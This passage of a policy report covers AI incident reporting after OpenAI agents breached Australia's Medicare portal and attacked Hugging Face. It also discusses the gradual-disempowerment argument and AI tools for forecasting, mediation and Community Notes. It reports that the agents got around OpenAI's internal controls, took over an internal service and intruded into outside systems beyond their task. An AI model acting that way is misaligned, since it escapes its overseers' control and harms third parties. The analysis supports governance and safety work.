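The Hugging Face attack is the incident most likely to fall under EU rules, because it was a serious cyberattack and one of the two models involved was a version of a commercial product. OpenAI could still argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype never meant for release. In the Medicare case, the agent was also internal, and the victim was outside the EU.

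Breaking into a computer system is not enough by itself to trigger the duty under California's law, which would also rule out the Anthropic and Google incidents. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI's agents deceived the company when they got around its controls in July, but the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

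A deadline like California's or New York's would have made a large difference in Australia, had one applied. Counting from 12 August, California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Neither deadline could have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner, because both periods begin only when the developer knows about it. A strict deadline may even give developers a reason not to search old records thoroughly, unless the law also requires monitoring.

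None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. The regulator has to pass the warning on, and a Californian emergency office may not know whom to contact in Canberra. In the Hugging Face case, a deadline would have changed little, since OpenAI informed the company on the day it linked its agents to the incident. A report of what OpenAI's staff found on 5 July would have been more useful, because agents had by then taken over an internal service but had not yet harmed anyone outside. Safety engineers call this a near miss, and most duties to report actual harm do not cover it.

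### Australia's plans and the US–China channel

Australian law imposed no such duty in 2026. As CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide whether to notify, and both said they would welcome a law. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

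Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another recommendation covers near misses and suggests legal protection for companies that disclose them early. The government has not published the review's findings or a deadline for reports. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned law.

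There is also no settled way for police to learn of such cases. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A report to an AI regulator would not necessarily change that, so the law will have to specify who passes the information to the police.

An incident can also involve two governments that distrust each other. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

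Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese ministry's network while searching for statistics, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect espionage. If American officials knew about the incident, they could call promptly to explain it, although Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them. But if the company took two months to find the incident and another month to report it, the call would come long after China had chosen its response. Between 13 and 20 July, OpenAI itself did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so no government could have learned it from the company.

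### Waiting for the facts or giving early notice

Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. That reasoning has some merit. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If it had sent a warning for every suspicious record, many would have been false, and each would have taken up a security team's time. The curl developers' experience shows how much time plausible but mistaken vulnerability reports can take up. Once they had begun, Services Australia's staff took two working days to confirm even OpenAI's fairly specific email.

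Delaying a public announcement also made sense while the portal was online, because news of the weakness could have helped other attackers find it. On 18 September, three days after the shutdown, the agency's head of information security still wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Secrecy did less to protect the portal by then, though his team was still going through the logs.

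Neither reason justifies keeping the victim uninformed for a month. A confidential message does not reveal the weakness to attackers, and a false alarm usually costs little. In an invented example, an agency spends $2,000 to check a warning, and an open weakness exposes it to an expected loss of $1,000 a day. If the company waits 29 days to be certain and the breach is real, the delay costs the agency an expected $29,000. If the company warns the agency at once and the breach is not real, the agency wastes $2,000. Warning at once is therefore better if the chance of a real breach is above 2,000/31,000, or about 6.5 per cent. The threshold would be higher if the agency needed evidence that the company had not yet gathered before it could check anything.

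Hugging Face showed that a company can disclose an incident before it has all the facts. In its statement of 16 July, the company separated what it had established from what it was still assessing, and promised to contact anyone affected. The EU's code of practice similarly provides for a short first report and fuller ones later.

OpenAI says it has adopted this approach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's promise that the company will notify people even when it does not fully understand a situation. He told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the 48-hour figure comes from the company, but it suggests that OpenAI could have shortened the longest delay in the Medicare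 case, the weeks before anyone noticed.

A fast warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Their email reached a public inbox, and the recipients treated it as a routine vulnerability report for four days before telling the country's cyber intelligence agency. A telephone number that AI companies and governments agree on in advance would cost very little and could have saved most of those four days.

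## Whether the damage can feed on itself and become permanent

After Services Australia read OpenAI's email, its staff confirmed the weakness and shut the portal, and the government began planning a law. People often repair damage this way, because someone notices the problem and still has the staff, authority and allies to fix it. Some researchers fear that AI could weaken these means of repair too, so that each failure would make the next one harder to fix, until people could no longer recover. This claim is much stronger than the claim that AI overloads courts or misleads nurses, and most of it still rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

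### The four steps of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Its hypothesis is that humans could gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces them in social institutions, even if no AI system rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might come to resemble these oil states.

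Applied to shared awareness and coordination, the argument becomes a loop:

1. **Institutions notice and repair less.** Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper with 30 authors, argue that AI can weaken a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. They name three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking) and feedback loops between people and AI.
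2. **More tasks pass to AI.** Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to faster and cheaper rivals that don't.
3. **Human skill and influence shrink.** People who offload their thinking get less practice. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and workers will stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even before it can.
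4. **Repair becomes harder still.** Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, call this pattern a disempowerment spiral. A threat weakens people's ability to respond to that same threat, so it grows and weakens them further.

Organised crime can take over a city through such a spiral. A gang bribes police officers and frightens witnesses, which makes the city worse at fighting gangs, so the gang can bribe and frighten more people. A spiral can reduce people's ability to understand a problem, carry out a solution or work together. It often leaves them less able to deal with other threats too, much as HIV leaves the body unable to fight infections that it would normally survive.

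An AI system's output can feed back into later AI systems through the public. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them. Kulveit and colleagues report that this text ended up in the training data of later models, and that a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour even in models from other companies. The harm was small in this case, but Yang and colleagues say that such feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform.

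Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one can just move the problem. For example, if AI replaced most workers, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect living standards, but citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

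### A tipping point in numbers

Let *C* be an institution's capacity to notice and repair problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it gains a tenth of its current capacity each year, because skilled staff train newcomers and improve procedures, and loses a fixed 0.06 as tasks pass to AI:

next year's capacity = *C* + 0.1*C* − 0.06

| Capacity now | Next year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
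| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.59 | 0.589 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The tipping point is 0.6, where the yearly gain equals the loss. The institution gets stronger above that point and weaker below it. The distance from 0.6 grows by 10 per cent a year in either direction, so a decline that begins just below 0.6 is slow at first. An institution that starts at 0.59 loses less than 0.02 in ten years, which few people would notice, but it reaches 0.5 after about 24 years and zero after about 43.

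The longer the government waits, the larger the rescue has to be. An institution at 0.5 needs a one-off boost of just over 0.1 to start growing again. Ten years later, it needs almost 0.26. The government could instead slow the loss to 0.04 a year, which would lower the tipping point to 0.4 and let an institution at 0.5 recover without a boost. After a ten-year delay, the same measure would fail because the institution would already be at 0.34, below the new tipping point.

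These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a threshold in a real institution. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points as an open research question. The model has a threshold because it assumes that strong institutions rebuild faster than weak ones while the yearly loss stays the same. The model makes the claim precise but provides no evidence for it.

### Which links have evidence

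*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step of a causal chain does not automatically support the other steps. If each of four steps had an independent 70 per cent chance of being real, the chance that all four were real would be only 24 per cent.

| Link | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI strains or misinforms institutions | Court filings, false chatbot answers, invented references | Documented, though the effects of flooding are mostly moderate |
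| Strained institutions hand work to AI | Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of 84 flooding cases | Some evidence |
| Reliance on AI weakens human skill | Deskilling studies with conflicting results | Uncertain |
| Lost skill makes institutions worse at repair | No direct measurement | Conjecture |
| The loop passes a point of no return | None | Conjecture |

An overloaded office may turn to AI, but it can also charge fees or redesign its forms. Using AI to sort letters is also very different from letting it make the decisions.

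Much of the research on skill is also limited because it compares different people at a single moment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which people who often used AI tools did worse on critical thinking. Frequent use may have weakened their thinking, or people who find such thinking hard may use AI more. The review calls for controlled, long-term studies of whether humanlike chatbots encourage people to hand over more of their reasoning.

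In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety research pays too much attention to vivid disasters and may overlook harm that builds up through daily use. They propose mechanisms to investigate and do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. Incident reports would not reveal this kind of harm, because it can build up without any single day's use going wrong.

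Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether people could still correct mistakes. Researchers could test that ability more directly by recording how long an agency takes to find and fix its own errors before it adopts AI and for several years afterwards.

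### Hartzog and Silbey's stronger claim

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that grows as AI takes over more human roles. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, an essay later published in the UC Law Journal. They argue that the design of current AI systems damages civic institutions, even when the systems work as intended and nobody misuses them.

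By institutions they mean the shared rules, roles and values of a field such as law, journalism or higher education, rather than a particular court or newspaper. People pass these on by working together, and revise them when circumstances change. Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways in which AI interferes:

- **It undermines expertise.** People give machines tasks that require skill and judgement. Their own skills fade, and they spend time repairing the machines' mistakes.
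- **It short-circuits decisions.** Automation removes the moments when people would have stopped, disagreed and taken responsibility. The institution then becomes worse at adapting.
- **It isolates people.** Staff and citizens deal with a machine instead of with one another, and lose the solidarity that makes honest disagreement possible.

The Dutch officers' argument over the size of a safety zone revealed that they understood the situation differently. An AI system that immediately recommended a zone might have saved them several minutes but hidden the disagreement.

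Hartzog and Silbey draw a much broader conclusion. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and write that an institution has a half-life from the moment it deploys them. They don't say how long that half-life is, so the claim is hard to test. It also fits poorly with some known results. Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI support, and curl's developers fixed bugs that AI-based tools had helped to find. These results don't rule out a slow loss of expertise or solidarity, but they show that AI can help people serve their institution's purpose.

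The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus strongly supports Hartzog and Silbey's essay, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he suggests adding the word "generative" to its title, because the critique concerns current approaches rather than every possible kind of AI. That change would leave out part of the argument, which also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute instead treats AI as a social technology, a way of organising relationships between people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these work by simplifying. A price reduces a complicated production process to one number, a census sorts people into categories, and a language model compresses an enormous body of text. Simplification lets millions of strangers coordinate, but it loses detail, and people in unusual circumstances often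 suffer as a result. The essay expects AI to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

Societies learned to govern older social technologies, including bureaucracy, through measures such as labour laws, competition rules and rights of appeal. This took generations and a great deal of conflict, so adjusting to AI may not be easy either. But bureaucracy also simplifies decisions and makes them impersonal, which is a reason to doubt that a technology must destroy institutions because it does so.

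Kulveit and colleagues would object that bureaucracies and markets still needed people. Officials could refuse orders and workers could strike, which helped societies bring these systems under control. If AI could do nearly all of their work, refusals and strikes would lose much of their force. The comparison with bureaucracy therefore fits AI that assists staff better than it fits AI that replaces them.

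### Whether institutions adapt in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise, protest and pass laws. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. A society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be very unlike those in the historical record.

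The model can include his objection. Suppose that any fall below 0.6 alarms people, and that their reforms restore a fifth of the shortfall each year. At 0.5 the shortfall is 0.1, so the reforms add 0.02, and capacity rises to 0.51 instead of falling to 0.49. The institution then recovers by itself. If the reforms restored only a twentieth of the shortfall, capacity would still fall, to 0.495. In this model, the institution recovers only if people make up more than a tenth of the shortfall each year.

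There are signs of such a response. The curl project changed its rules when bad reports piled up, and Australia plans to make AI companies report incidents. But in both cases people knew that something had gone wrong. A decline spread over decades might cause little alarm, and it would weaken people's ability to agree on the problem and trust one another to act, which reform requires. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies took years to learn how to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and that AI could produce new problems faster than people learn to recognise them. Companies would also have more reason to evade rules that cost them a lot of money.

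Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. Similarly, a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. His objection makes a quiet, one-way slide less likely, but the conflict he expects could also damage coordination.

### Whether competition rewards accuracy

Competition might preserve accuracy without a government plan, because a company that acts on false information should lose money and a newspaper that prints fakes should lose readers. For example, photo agencies dropped the Iranian supplier SalamPix once its pictures looked unreliable, since their customers would otherwise have stopped trusting them.

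This works only to the extent that the people who make mistakes also bear the losses. Suppose a company lets AI make 100 decisions, of which three are wrong, and each error costs the company $500 and other people $1,000. Checking all 100 decisions at $20 each would cost the company $2,000 and save it only $1,500, so it won't check them, even though checking would prevent $4,500 of harm in total. Competition makes checking even less likely, because a rival that doesn't check can charge lower prices. If the company had to compensate everyone it harmed, the same $2,000 of checking would save it $4,500.

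Online attention can even reward inaccuracy directly, as X's payments to creators of AI-generated war videos did.

Accuracy alone would not preserve human understanding. A company could rely on an AI system that is nearly always right while its managers no longer understand why. They would make good decisions until conditions changed, then have little idea what to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on competition between states in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people. The best reply to the objection is therefore that competition rewards results, and preserves human understanding only while that understanding helps produce them.

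### Whether people can take tasks back

Handing a task to AI is usually reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment, because people who delegate may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way to restore human influence remains. The experienced Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI in colonoscopy showed no clear loss of skill.

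Reversal becomes harder when an institution has stopped training people. Suppose an office has 100 experts and hires no more because AI does most of the work. A tenth of the remaining experts leave each year. When the office wants to return to human work, each expert can train one newcomer in two years, and the newcomers can then train others. Ignoring further departures, the office needs this long to get back to 100:

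| Years without hiring | Experts left | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 10 |

Even after 30 years, the office can recover if it has a decade to do so. That supports the objection, and real offices could also ask retired staff or foreign colleagues for help. For the loss to be permanent, the skill would have to disappear almost everywhere, along with the records people could relearn it from. But ten years is far too long in an emergency, and an office with no experts left could not start recovering without outside help.

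Competition is a bigger obstacle to reversal than training. If only one company takes tasks back from AI, it may lose customers to the others, even if every company would prefer that they all take tasks back together. Each will act only if it expects the others to act, like the two agencies that stayed out because neither trusted the other to respond. Taking tasks back therefore depends on the ability to coordinate, which the loop would weaken.

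### Whether power passes to AI or to a few people

Perhaps the owners of AI companies or the leaders of powerful states would gain the influence that everyone else loses. Power has often become concentrated among a few people, but it has never passed to machines. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list the concentration of power as one of seven ways AI could damage democratic systems. If governments and employers need people's work less, citizens lose bargaining power in several areas of life at once.

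It might make little difference to most citizens whether a dictator or a computer program chose the targets of an automated police force, since neither would need officers' consent. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the powerful few could keep control. AI systems might work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise, and a president who relies on AI to explain both the law and the state of the country has little basis for overruling it. Ownership may not be enough to keep them in control either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

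That reply is speculative. Human rulers grow old, quarrel and need loyal subordinates, which has helped to end many dictatorships. Automated police and administrators would make rulers less dependent on subordinates, but rulers would still die and have rivals. Rulers may also benefit from public confusion, since people who can't agree on what is happening find it harder to organise against them. The loss of shared awareness would then be partly deliberate, and better fact-checking tools would help only if people were free to use them.

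### When lost coordination would matter for the long-term future

Most failures of coordination do not threaten humanity's long-term future, even when they kill many people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically end humanity, because people live in many places and can adapt. A loss of coordination would threaten that future if it coincided with another catastrophe or removed people's means of correcting course.

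*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how minor disruptions could gradually wear down a society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In the tipping-point model, an institution with a capacity of 0.8 and another with 0.65 are both above the tipping point of 0.6 and getting stronger, so neither would worry an observer. If a pandemic then reduces each one's capacity by 0.1, the stronger institution falls to 0.7 and recovers to 0.71 the following year, while the weaker one falls to 0.55 and keeps declining.

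The fire in South Korea's data centre took down the disease-reporting system. If a dangerous epidemic had begun during the outage, health officials might have noticed it later than usual. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have a similar worry that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to respond to more dangerous AI systems.

Even without a disaster, people could also lose the means to correct course. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably in a growing economy but can no longer change its direction. Elections would still take place, but politicians would depend on AI to understand what the laws said and what their options were. The loss would not be permanent if people could still vote for a different system and had the skills to run it.

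Even temporary damage to shared awareness can have permanent effects. *AI for epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will confront humanity with a series of decisions that affect all of civilisation, and argues that the outcome could depend on how well people understand their situation at the time. For example, a government might give an automated system control of its security forces while the public can't agree on what is happening. People might later recognise the mistake but be unable to undo it, because the security forces would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

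## Tools and measures proposed to strengthen shared awareness and coordination

AI might also help people understand their situation before they make decisions they can't undo. Provenance records and personhood credentials each protect one kind of evidence, while other proposals aim to improve how a whole society checks claims, anticipates trouble and reaches agreements. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes about 20 of these broader proposals in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). They are ideas for developers, so most evidence on whether they would work has to come from other sources.

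### Tracking who has been reliable

In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), the part of the series on public information, one proposal is a browser tool that shows how often a public figure's past statements proved right. It would work in four steps:

1. Software collects the person's public statements.
2. It picks out claims that someone could check and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
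3. A language model compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did.
4. The tool calculates a score for each type of claim and lets readers inspect the evidence behind it.

Before relying on a minister's assurance about emergency supplies, a mayor could check a record of the minister's past claims and see that the last three such assurances were false. Forethought hopes such records would also discourage people from making false claims.

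Early prototypes exist of tools that score how often a person's claims and predictions prove correct, and Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. The scores are harder to interpret, because they depend on how difficult the predictions were. A commentator who gets 50 safe predictions right scores 100 per cent, while one who gets 35 of 50 difficult predictions right scores 70 per cent but may be more useful. Small differences also mean little. A score of 70 per cent based on 100 claims has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the tool couldn't reliably rank that person below someone with 75 per cent.

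People would also have to trust the grading. If the model misgrades 5 per cent of all claims at random, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time scores 77 per cent. Bias does more damage. If the model wrongly rejects a tenth of one party's true claims but grades the other party perfectly, two politicians who are each right 80 per cent of the time score 72 and 80 per cent. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to be able to audit the method and perhaps individual grades. It expects people with poor scores to attack the tool, set up rival tools or sue.

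### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) covers tools for understanding what is happening and what may come next. One would let people request a forecast as easily as they use a search engine. Suppose a hospital manager asks whether a flood will cut off her building. The system turns this into a precise question, such as whether the river will rise above four metres at the nearest gauge by Friday noon. It looks up how often similar rivers have done so, searches for current information and gives a probability. It also explains how the precise question differs from hers, since the access road might flood before the river reaches four metres.

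A forecast of this kind could help the two agencies that would each respond only if they thought the other was more than 60 per cent likely to respond. The forecast alone covers only the river, not whether either agency will respond. But if they agree beforehand that both will act whenever a shared forecast passes a certain figure, each has much less reason to doubt that the other will act.

Forethought says that current AI systems are "comparable to strong human performers" at forecasting. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They scored 0.081 and the model scored 0.101. The test uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better,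 and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 before adjustment. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, but newer models may already have closed the gap.

Even a model that matches superforecasters on average could fail in a crisis. Forethought notes that language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data, and that some of the most important questions have few useful precedents.

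Scenario planning explores several possible futures instead of giving one probability. A planner describes a situation and a proposed action, such as evacuating a district a day early. AI systems play the people and organisations involved, and another AI system, the "game master", decides what happens after each move. The software repeats this hundreds of times and reports which events most affected the outcome.

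Basic scenario tools are already feasible, but their accuracy is hard to check because a scenario for 2030 can't be compared with the facts until then. Running a scenario many times doesn't solve this. If 80 per cent of 500 runs end in a successful evacuation, the statistical margin of error is only about 3.5 percentage points, but every run may share the false assumption that residents will obey the order. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained only on text from before those events. Planners can still use the scenarios to find possibilities they had overlooked, as long as they don't treat the percentages as forecasts.

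### The Habermas Machine and AI mediation

Agreeing on the facts still leaves people with different priorities. The best-known test of AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. Named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it helps small groups write a joint statement on a political question:

1. Each person writes down an opinion privately.
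2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one.
4. The participants criticise the chosen draft, and the system writes a revised version.

The research involved 5,734 participants in Britain. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views tended to move closer together after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

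A preference of 56 per cent is only a little above an even split. The human mediators were participants assigned to that role, so the result does not show that the machine outperforms professional mediators. The groups had no budget to divide or emergency to handle. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong.

A separate problem is that people may not want to take part. In a later survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be lower quality. If the people who distrust AI stay away, even a well-written statement may not represent the community.

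Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a similar system that would interview up to 300 people separately, map where they disagree and propose next steps. This could have helped the Dutch officers who wanted different safety zones, if it had revealed that one of them was thinking of an explosion on a more open site. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) suggests also linking such discussions to computer models of policy. AI would turn participants' local knowledge into data for the model, then explain the results to them in plain language. Brookings presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

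### Negotiation and confidential checks

Forethought also proposes giving each side in a negotiation its own AI delegate. Each delegate would learn what its side wants and negotiate through a neutral mediator, which could receive confidential information without passing it on. Suppose a city would pay up to €100,000 to borrow its neighbour's flood pumps, and the neighbour would accept as little as €80,000. A mediator given both limits could propose €90,000.

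However, both sides have a reason to lie to the mediator. If the city claims it can pay only €85,000 and the neighbour claims to need €95,000, the mediator finds no possible deal and both lose. Forethought acknowledges that mathematical results rule out a complete solution unless the system gives up many good deals. Making delegates serve their side's real interests, rather than please it in the short term, is also an unsolved problem. People can already try such delegates on low-stakes questions, such as the temperature of a shared office, but Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today.

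A related proposal would let an AI auditor read an organisation's confidential records, answer questions that both sides had agreed on and then delete its copy. This could have helped after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine only one week of events. But an auditor is useful only if the organisation can't give it altered records. Forethought also considers the most useful versions technically difficult.

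### AI-written Community Notes

The largest real-world test of any of these ideas is taking place in Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them, and X introduced this system in September 2025. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, which X has also tried. Users flag a post, AI drafts a note, and contributors rate the draft.

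AI-written notes quickly became common on X. According to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent, according to the news site Indicator. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June one program, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent by itself. They work for the company that runs both X and this program, so these are the company's own figures. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent in about a year.

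Whether AI-written notes are better than human ones depends on which notes are compared. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes over seven months, while Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer against people who had written notes on the same posts.

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
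| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute's comparison probably favours AI. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, which tend to attract more raters, while people also write notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone rates. The other comparison favours people because, where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human ones came first, and early notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the share that would have qualified for display did not differ significantly. AI notes therefore seem at least as helpful as typical human notes on the same posts.

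Notes rated helpful are not necessarily accurate, though. About 37 per cent of critical ratings of the AI writer's notes were for being unnecessary, compared with 26 per cent for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind of fabrication that spread during the wars in Iran.

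The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, the chatbot that wrongly placed the ruined Minab school in Peshawar and Kabul. But it has more safeguards than the chatbot's public replies seemed to have. If a draft note claims that someone has reused an old picture, another check compares the picture with the cited source and should block the note unless the two match exactly. This check might have stopped the Peshawar error, and human raters would have had another chance to catch it.

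### Why faster writing does not mean a fast correction

These safeguards take time. R Street Institute found that raters reached a verdict a median of 6.0 hours after an AI note was written, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes. AI can write a note in minutes, but volunteers still have to rate it. AI writers may also start late, because in June 2026 half the posts in the largest set available to them were more than three hours old when they were added, although a tenth were added within nine minutes.

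Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note was attached. Suppose half of a false post's remaining views occur in each three-hour period, and a note reduces the views still to come by 46 per cent. A note that appears after an hour would then prevent about 37 per cent of all views, compared with about 12 per cent for one that appears after six hours.

Forethought proposes extending such notes to the whole web and using AI to predict which ones readers will find helpful, so that some can appear before people have rated them. Those notes would appear hours sooner, but without a human check when reliable information is scarcest. One compromise would be to release a note early only if it quotes an official warning or a source that people have already verified.

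### Measuring a country's resilience

A government deciding which tools to support first needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. The framework divides the assessment into three parts. They tried it on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, their indicators included the following:

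| Part | Meaning | Australian data |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Background conditions that expose a country to harm | 97.1% internet penetration; 30.5% of businesses with at least ten staff attacked, compared with an OECD average of 19.5% |
| **Coping capacity** | Means of responding and recovering just after a shock | A national response centre open around the clock; 1.8 million software developers on GitHub |
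| **Adaptive capacity** | Longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe | 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

A government applying the framework to AI agents that break into public databases would choose indicators for each part and collect data from statistics, experts and its own agencies. It would then compare the results with a target or with other countries, pay for improvements and measure again. Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia an overall score because they had no target and no comparable data for other countries. Some indicators are also rough substitutes. For example, the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, is a weak measure of how many people can stop an intruder.

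In the Medicare breach the following year, Services Australia took days to pass on OpenAI's warning, even though Australia had a national response centre. An indicator that records only whether a centre exists would miss this delay. A government could instead send each agency a test warning and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can shut a system down.

The framework could also measure shared awareness more directly. Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending it to overreliance on AI and loss of skills but haven't yet done so. Before the 2025 fire, South Korea could have counted how many of its systems had standby servers, and the low number would have been a clear warning.

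The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats resilience as a backup because safeguards on AI systems will probably not prevent every incident. It recommends stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats.

The evidence for these measures varies. A practised fallback can keep a service running, as English doctors showed when they switched to paper in 2024. Detectors of AI-generated images are less dependable, because even a fairly accurate one can mislead a newsroom. Gandhi and colleagues, citing the review's 2025 edition, say that evidence on how well technical and policy measures work is still emerging. Governments will therefore have to choose some measures before they are well tested, which is a reason to start with those that also help against fires,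 storms and ordinary software faults.

### Collusion and the case for defence-favoured tools

Tools that help a town agree on a flood barrier could also help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. Forethought lists both dangers and adds that automated deals may weaken the social pressure to behave decently. Better forecasts could help people manipulate others. If accuracy keeps improving with more computing power, the richest users will have the best forecasts.

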